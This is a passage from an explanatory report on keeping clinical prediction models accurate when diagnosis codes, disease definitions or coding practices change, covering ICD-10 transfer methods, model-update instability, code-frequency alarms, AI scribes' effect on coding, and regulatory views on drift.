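Wang tested the harder case, in which a hospital has the new code book but no notes coded with it. The software learned from ICD-9 notes how to match phrases in a note to the meaning of a code description. A text encoder turned each description into numbers representing its meaning, and Wang kept the encoder fixed during training so that it would not become specialised to the old codes. Switching to ICD-10 then took less than a second of computation on the new descriptions.

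On 13,783 hospital stays by patients who were not in the training data, the F1 score was 32.2. This was higher than any version of the official mappings achieved, but far below the 58.5 of software trained on ICD-10 notes. The score was 50.8 when Wang counted only the first three characters of each diagnosis code. A setting that favoured rare codes scored 10.5 on them, about the same as Liu and Nguyen's 10.7, but lowered the overall score to 28.0. Adding a language model to check the proposed codes raised the overall score on 1,000 stays from 32.4 to 40.6 and took about 13 seconds per stay.

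The method did worst on injuries, obstetrics and surgical procedures. For procedures, the official mappings were better, and using them only where an old code had one or two translations raised the score from 3.1 to 14.7. Wang could predict some of the weakness by measuring how far each new code's meaning was from anything in ICD-9. The nearest quarter of codes had an average F1 of 14.3, compared with 4.2 for the furthest quarter. A hospital could use that distance to decide which codes human coders should handle first.

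Models trained on patient records can use the same idea. *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaced codes with their descriptions so that hospitals with different code systems could share one model, which did better overall than a model that used the codes. *MedRep* (2025) goes further and learns from a short generated account of each concept's clinical background.

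In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads text descriptions still works when the names in patient records change. They trained the model on records from a children's hospital in Toronto, using a frozen text encoder instead of a fixed vocabulary. The model handled laboratory values separately, mostly as positions between the lower and upper limits of the normal range. Across 74 prediction tasks, it matched a fixed-vocabulary model of the same design. They then rewrote the same patients' histories, replacing all the standard names used in training with the hospital's own. Without retraining, the model reached 97.1% of the average AUROC of a model trained on the hospital's names.

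That percentage makes the result look slightly better than it is, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the comparison model had an AUROC of 0.85, 97.1% of it would be about 0.825, a loss of 7% of the model's advantage over guessing. That is still a small loss for a change that would have stopped the fixed-vocabulary model from working at all.

At the Boston hospital, the fixed-vocabulary model discarded the 69% of events it had no token for, and PORTER did better on 31 of 36 tasks. But a fixed-vocabulary model can lose most events without failing completely. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), models from the same children's hospital lacked tokens for 69.8% of the Boston events, yet the best of them averaged an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for models trained in Boston.

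Descriptions can repair a model after a change of code set or vocabulary, but not after a redefinition, because "Type 2 diabetes without complications" reads the same whatever the threshold is. Conversely, a new name can cause problems even when the patients are the same. A text encoder trained before May 2026 was probably not trained on the name "polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome", and may place it some way from "polycystic ovary syndrome". A team can check by comparing the lists of numbers the encoder produces for the two names before relying on them.

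### Updates that change individual patients' results

Each time a hospital retrains a model, the new version can have the same AUROC as the old one but give different answers for some patients. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the data, the type of model and the settings stay the same, because training is partly random.

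Refitting a model can also change how it relates patients' characteristics to their risk. In British Columbia, So and colleagues fitted ICD-9 and ICD-10 models of death after a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but men had a lower risk than women in the ICD-9 models and a higher risk in the ICD-10 models.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four ways of updating a model that predicts which weeks will bring a child or young adult with type 1 diabetes several episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided data on 496 people into six periods and either never retrained the model, retrained it on the latest period only, retrained it on a random sample of past data, or retrained it on all the data so far. Retraining on a random sample or on all the data gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, compared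 with 0.59 to 0.62 for the other two policies. From one version of the model to the next, up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk.

Retraining on all the data gave the most consistent predictions. Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest period alone consistently widened the gaps between groups of patients. Their averages support this for age, parents' education and household income, but not for sex, where retraining on the latest period alone gave the smallest gap in the share of high-risk weeks caught. Unstable predictions were more common among older children (4.2%, against 1.3% among younger ones) and in lower-income households (5.4%, against 3.6%). The study is small and its models are weak, so these figures are a reason to check other models but are not reliable estimates of what those checks would find.

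An update can cause larger disruption when it adds a new kind of input, a natural step after a disease is redefined to depend on a new test. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied 78,475 emergency visits at one US hospital. Their original model predicted hospital admission from triage details and vital signs. One update added laboratory results, which only some patients had three hours after arrival, and a second retrained the model on its old inputs.

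The update with laboratory results caught more of the admitted patients overall. But an alert list of the top 20% of scores caught only 4.2% of admitted patients who had no results yet, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Patients with results had moved up the list and displaced untested patients, about whom nobody had learned anything new. The overall AUROC and calibration both improved, so the hospital would not have seen the problem from either measure.

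Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss, with almost no downside. Methods designed to preserve the old order of the untested patients helped only a little.

To find such changes, a team can use rank-based compatibility, a measure from earlier work by Ötleş and colleagues:

compatibility = pairs that both models order correctly ÷ pairs that the old model orders correctly

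Each pair has one patient with the outcome and one without. Suppose the old model orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly and the new one 85, but only 74 pairs are in both sets. The AUROC has risen from 0.80 to 0.85, but the new model gets six pairs wrong that the old one got right, so compatibility is 74 ÷ 80 = 92.5%. Siddappa and colleagues calculate compatibility separately for patients with and without the new data, and compare the result with ordinary retraining, because retraining alone also reorders some pairs. The same comparison works after a code change. A team that counts how many patients cross the alert threshold should first count how many cross it between two retrained copies of the same model.

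### Matching the repair to the change

| What changed | First repair to try | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The codes, while the disease concept stayed the same | Remap the inputs; group codes into concepts at the next retraining | A translation table and clinicians to check the lists | One code splits into many, or a concept gains or loses patients |
| The record system or its local identifiers | Group identifiers into concepts, or train on text descriptions | The name of every identifier and expert time | Groupings fit only one hospital |
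| Codes that nobody can translate reliably | Drop them and retrain on old data | The old training data | The codes held information that no other input has, or they are the label |
| The code set that automated coding software must assign | Train on notes from both versions, using code descriptions | Old coded notes, the new code book and, for good accuracy, some newly coded notes | Weak on procedures, injuries and codes unlike any old one |
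| The true disease rate, while cases look as they did before | Prevalence correction | About 1,200 recent patients with known outcomes | The cases or the coding changed too |
| How readily coders record the disease | Recalibrate on recent patients | Recent labels, and laboratory results or prescriptions to confirm the cause | Recording changed more for some patients than for others |
| The criteria, where old records hold the measurements | Relabel by program, retest, then retrain if needed | Stored measurements and a written rule | Different teams write different rules |
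| The criteria, where the new ones need a test or an expert | Experts relabel old cases, then the team retrains | Slides, tissue or genetic results | Patients without the test drop out and bias the rest |
| Only the name | Add the new name to search terms and code lists | The official announcement and any new codes | A text encoder does not recognise the new name |
| The inputs, because a new test became available | Retrain, with separate alert thresholds for patients without the test | Recent patients with and without the test | Untested patients fall off the alert list |

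## Monitoring the categories a deployed model depends on

A hospital or vendor has to notice that a category has changed before it can choose a repair. Code sets change on published dates, so it needs a calendar of those dates. Medical societies announce new definitions on no fixed schedule, so it needs someone to read their publications. Coding practice shifts without any announcement, so it needs to regularly count the codes that arrive from each site.

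### The register and the calendar

A register lists every code set and definition that each model uses, as an input or as the target. Each row gives the version, the effective date, the exact codes or thresholds, the body that can revise them, and the staff member who monitors that body. Most of this is already on the model's specification sheet. Staff can also use the register to find every model affected by a change, for example when a panel revises the SOFA score.

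Each register row needs the codes themselves because a name doesn't reliably identify which codes were used. *Cardiorespiratory Fitness, Coronary Artery Calcium, and Risk of Later-Life Dementia* identified dementia in Medicare claims using one list of ICD-9-CM codes up to September 2015 and a list of 22 ICD-10-CM codes afterwards. One qualifying claim in a three-year period was enough. The study took this rule from Medicare's Chronic Conditions Warehouse, and its lists, dates and claim count would make a good register row. But according to *Case Definition for Diagnosed Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Medicare*, the Warehouse list leaves out frontotemporal dementia, which the fitness study's list includes as G31.01 and G31.09. There is no agreed set of codes for identifying dementia in Medicare data. Most lists that researchers write themselves omit R54, "age-related physical debility",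 which the Warehouse list includes.

A calendar drawn up in December 2026 might begin like this:

| Date | Change | Models to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New US billing codes for maternity care | Any that identify births or prenatal visits from billed services |
| March and September 2027 | New US editions of SNOMED CT | Any whose phenotype rules list SNOMED CT concepts |
| 1 October 2027 | Yearly ICD-10-CM update | Any that read diagnosis codes |
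| 2028 | New guideline on PMOS, formerly PCOS | Any that predict it or use it as an input |
| 2031 | Target date for ICD-11 in Australia and Korea | Any sold there |
| No date | Possible new sepsis criteria built on SOFA-2 | Sepsis alerts |

The data can start to change before the official date or keep changing after it. According to Arkansas Blue Cross and Blue Shield, an insurer, the American Medical Association will delete 17 maternity codes, add 12 and revise 6 on 1 January 2027. Because some pregnancies will span that date, the insurer is adapting its claims systems early. A woman who conceived in the summer of 2026 may have old codes for her first visits and new ones for the birth, so a model that uses records from the whole pregnancy has to handle both.

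Before each change takes effect, the team reruns the model on the same past patients, using the old and new labels for a redefinition or the old and new codes for a code change. The team records the dated result in the register so that nobody has to reconstruct it after a complaint.

### One frequency alarm, worked through

D62 is the ICD-10-CM code for acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. In the hospitals where use of the code grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with this code rose from 4.0% in the second quarter of 2022 to 12.3% in the first quarter of 2025.

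Suppose one such hospital has 100 maternity admissions a week. At the old rate it expects 4 with D62, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 1.96. A common rule triggers an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected one. The threshold here is 4 + 5.9 = 9.9, so 10 or more admissions with D62 would trigger it.

The binomial distribution gives the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of 10 or more cases when nothing has changed:

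1 − Σ (k from 0 to 9) C(100, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(100 − k) = 0.0068

That is about one false alarm every 146 weeks, or nearly three years. Counts of an uncommon code are skewed upwards, so the usual bell-curve figure for three standard deviations, 0.13%, is about a fifth of the true rate.

The rule gives about one false alarm in three years for a single code at one site, but a hospital group that watches 200 codes at 10 sites makes 2,000 checks a week. If all the codes were as common as D62, the group would get 14 false alarms a week, and staff would soon ignore them. Requiring a high count two weeks running fixes this, but it also delays the detection of real changes.

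| Rule | False alarms from 2,000 checks a week | Chance of catching a sudden rise to 12.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more in one week | About 14 a week | 80% in the first week |
| 10 or more in two weeks running | About one every 11 weeks | 64% in the first two weeks |

Real counts vary more than the formula assumes, because of holidays, staff changes and batches of late claims. Before using the rule, the team should run it on last year's data and count how often it would have raised an alarm.

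The actual rise in D62 was gradual, at about 0.75 percentage points a quarter. If software recalculates the expected rate every quarter, the baseline rises along with use of the code and the alarm may never sound, so the baseline should stay at the rate in the model's training data. Even with a fixed baseline, weekly counts are poor at detecting slow change. At a rate of 6%, the one-week rule has only an 8% chance of sounding the alarm in any given week. A quarterly total works better because the hospital expects 52 cases over 13 weeks and a rate of 6% gives 78, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number.

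A code that disappears needs its own rule, because three standard deviations below the usual weekly count of 4 is less than zero, and no count can fall that low. In ordinary conditions, 1.7% of weeks have no D62 cases, so a single empty week means little. Three empty weeks in a row would happen by chance about five times in a million.

When an alarm sounds, the next step is to check a measure that doesn't depend on the code. Transfusions in the fast-growing hospitals rose only from 0.8% to 1.2% of maternity admissions. At the example hospital, the same pattern would mean about eight more anaemia codes a week but only one more transfusion every two or three weeks. A model that treats D62 as a sign of serious bleeding would count three times as many cases, though the patients had hardly changed. One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9%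 to 23.5% of maternity admissions, and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. The insurer had a financial interest in this result, but the transfusion figures are consistent with it.

### Whether AI tools are changing the codes

Wennberg and colleagues suggest that the rise came partly from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and AI coding tools, which search the record for diagnoses that a hospital can bill. They infer this from timing, and their analysis does not compare hospitals with and without the tools.

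The fast-growing hospitals may have been partly catching up with the others. They started at 4.0%, while the rest started at 7.9% and ended at 8.2%, so catching up would account for about half of the rise. Hospitals can also catch up without AI. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, documentation staff who review maternity cases often record this anaemia, especially after a caesarean.

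A comparison between users and non-users is stronger evidence. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, and compared the change in adopters' billing with the change in the other physicians' billing over the same period. US payers price a doctor's work in relative value units. Adopters billed 0.04 more of these units per visit and 1.81 more per week, and insurers did not reject their claims more often. A Jay Holmgren, the lead author, told the University of California, San Francisco, that this was initial evidence that scribes change how physicians code and bill.

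That study measured the size of the bill, and there is less evidence on diagnoses, which most models use as input. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a cancer practice, Texas Oncology, where scribes raised the number of documented diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They also cite a Virginia health system that recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that increase Medicare payments, though the company that sold the scribe published that figure.

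Hospitals dispute that any of this shows overcoding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to older and sicker patients, the move of simpler care out of hospitals, and changes in the coding rules. Dai and colleagues add that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions, so a longer list of diagnoses can be more accurate. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the notes became more accurate for diagnosis billing in a randomised trial.

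Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* also favours fuller documentation as the explanation. At six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But the study is weak evidence for either side because it had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and scribes were not yet common for much of the period.

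The argument intensified in the autumn of 2026. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reported a second Blue Cross analysis, which attributed $942 million in extra costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding. Companies that make the tools replied that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). In October the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, concluded that AI scribes and billing tools are raising costs. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) gives the example of a health system that earned $1,004 more per provider each month. Earlier in the year, Axios' *Future of Health Care* had reported that insurers and providers in the institute's working group agreed that coding had become more intensive, though they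 still lacked good data for 2025.

So scribes probably raise doctors' billing slightly, but it is much less certain that they caused the large jumps in hospital diagnoses. Whether the added diagnoses are justified matters a great deal to whoever pays, but less for a deployed model's accuracy, because the model can go wrong either way. In the hypothetical admission model, a patient with only diabetes has a predicted risk of 23%. If a scribe adds mild heart failure that the doctor would once have left out, the predicted risk rises to 35%. The model learned its weight for heart failure from patients whose doctors thought the condition worth recording, and those patients were probably sicker than this one.

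A hospital can look for this effect in its own data by comparing code frequencies in clinics with and without a scribe or coding tool. To allow this, the register should include the date each clinic started using one. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. GAO, the US government's audit agency, warns that some tools may not store recordings, which limits such checks, so a buyer should settle whether recordings will be kept before signing a contract.

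### The same code in different places

Each site needs its own baseline because coding habits differ between sites even when nothing is changing. *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia* (Spoto, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.05 million Medicare hospital stays with a dementia code from 2016 to 2018. Vague codes such as F03.90, unspecified dementia, appeared in more than 75% of the stays. Across states, the share of patients with an Alzheimer's code ranged from 42.1% to 59.3%, and the share with a vascular dementia code ranged from 6.4% to 15.8%.

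The team also measured which kinds of code tend to occur together, or to follow one another in a patient's later stays. It then scored how closely each state's pattern matched the national one, with 1 for a perfect match. Florida scored 1.00, Mississippi 0.99, Utah 0.84 and Montana 0.77. Counties with more rural residents, and those with more Black or Hispanic dementia patients, tended to score lower. Patients often moved from a specific code to a vaguer one, the opposite of what a specialist's work-up should produce. Spoto and colleagues suspect this is partly because record software carries old codes forward.

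The study's term for the loss of meaning is "diagnostic signal decay". The similarity score measures this only indirectly, because a high score shows that a state's coding resembles the national pattern, which consists mostly of vague codes. State size can also affect the score, since a large state like Florida contributes much of the national average and a small state has noisier data. Without chart reviews, the study cannot separate differences in documentation from differences in disease or access to specialists. It also covers only hospital patients.

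The Signal Fidelity Index, from the same research group, moves from places to individual patients. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Fidelity Index-Aware Calibration for Dementia Predictions Across Heterogeneous Real-World Data*, built it from six components, which CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) explains:

- the share of specific rather than vague codes
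- whether diagnoses stay stable from visit to visit
- how scattered the codes are
- whether they come from suitable settings, such as a specialist clinic
- whether the patient's drugs match the diagnosis
- whether the recorded course of the disease is consistent

The index is the average of the six after rescaling, so it measures how specific and coherent a record is. It doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right. A record would score well if every doctor copied the same wrong Alzheimer's code and the prescription matched it.

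The group uses the index to adjust a model's predictions:

adjusted risk = raw risk × [1 + α × (patient's index − reference index) ÷ reference index]

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and Cheng and colleagues found that 2.0 worked best. With a reference index of 0.60, a patient with an index of 0.45 and a raw risk of 40% gets an adjusted risk of 20%. A patient with an index of 0.75 and the same raw risk gets 60%. If the second patient's raw risk were 70%, the adjusted risk would be 105%, so the formula needs a cap.

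In 2,500 synthetic datasets of 1,000 patients each, the correction raised recall, the share of true cases found, by 32.5%. Later simulations of six conditions also showed gains. All of these patients were simulated, with coding patterns the group chose, and CLAI describes validation on real patients as essential. It gives the example of a model that fails when a Boston hospital's software moves to rural Mississippi, one of the states that matched the national pattern most closely.

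A harder problem is that the correction lowers the score of anyone with a thin or vague record. That makes sense for deciding whether to trust an existing dementia code, but in a clinic looking for people with undiagnosed dementia, it would lower the scores of the patients who see specialists least. Until someone tests the correction on real outcomes, its components are more useful for checking a new site. Before switching the model on, a vendor can compare the site's share of vague codes, and how well its diagnoses match its drugs, with the training data.

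### What regulators ask

In the United States, the main instrument is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer sets out in advance which parts of a model it may change, how it will test each change, and how it will reverse an update that makes the model worse. Lee, Choi and colleagues observe in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* that these plans give less structure for unplanned changes. A manufacturer can foresee that a panel will one day revise a disease's criteria, but not when or how. It could still specify in its plan how it would relabel the data and test the model.

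European rules put more weight on documentation. The EU AI Act is likely to class AI medical devices as high-risk, which brings duties for the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them. Lee and colleagues list detailed technical records and monitoring after sale among the requirements. They add that under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer may be strictly liable if poor documentation prevents a court from working out how a failure happened. A dated register of the categories a model depends on would help the court do this.

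A working group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) distinguishes three kinds of drift in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026). In covariate drift the inputs change, in target drift the distribution of outcomes changes, and in concept drift the relation between inputs and the correct answer changes. The group classes both revised diagnostic criteria and the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 as concept drift.

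This suits a redefinition well but a code change less well, because switching codes can also leave a model's inputs empty, which is covariate drift under the same scheme. The review recommends performance measures such as AUROC for detecting concept drift, but these won't detect a society's new criteria if the hospital still labels patients by the old ones. The thyroid classifier would have kept its PPV of 42% for as long as pathologists went on calling the renamed tumours cancer. The hospital can learn of such a change only through scheduled checks for new criteria or from a clinician who reads the journals.

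Rotalinti and colleagues match the response to the risk that drift poses, and they do not describe a specific duty to report a revised disease definition. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system may call for suspension, urgent investigation or notification of the authorities, while one caused by a new clinical guideline would probably lead to an update. On this account, a manufacturer may need to report a revision's effect on patients rather than the revision itself. The review is an expert consensus without the force of law, so a manufacturer should ask each regulator in writing whether a revision on its calendar counts as a reportable change.

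According to the review, emerging guidance makes the manufacturer or software provider mainly responsible for monitoring drift, while regulators check through audits and surveillance duties. The manufacturer therefore has to notice when a medical society rewrites a definition, since the society has not sold a device. This seems reasonable even though the company did not make the change, because it knows which definition it used in training, and the society usually does not know that the model exists. Buyers can require the vendor to list its definitions and to send test results under both the old and new versions within a fixed time after any definition changes.

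### Who decides

A hospital that builds its own model has no vendor to monitor the disease categories the model depends on. Even a hospital that buys its models needs named people, with deputies, to handle alarms, because an alarm that goes to a committee can wait a month. A clinician judges whether a change in the categories affects care, an analyst reruns the model, and one senior person has the authority to switch it off. They should agree in advance on what action each finding will lead to.

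| Finding | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An input has gone blank for some patients | Suspend the model for those patients until someone remaps the codes | Diabetes inputs after a code switch |
| The model still works, but a published figure is now false | Withdraw the figure the same day | The 42% chance of cancer after a suspicious thyroid result |
| Experts disagree about the new definition | Continue, report accuracy under both, and set a review date | SOFA and SOFA-2 |
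| A code has become more frequent, with no matching change in treatment | Continue if staff use only the ranking and it still holds; recalibrate before anyone relies on the percentages | D62 in maternity admissions |

Suspending the model can also harm patients, because staff may miss cases it would have caught. Before deciding, the senior person should therefore know what staff will do without it, such as returning to a manual sepsis screen. The register then records the decision, the evidence, the senior person's name and the date of the next review.
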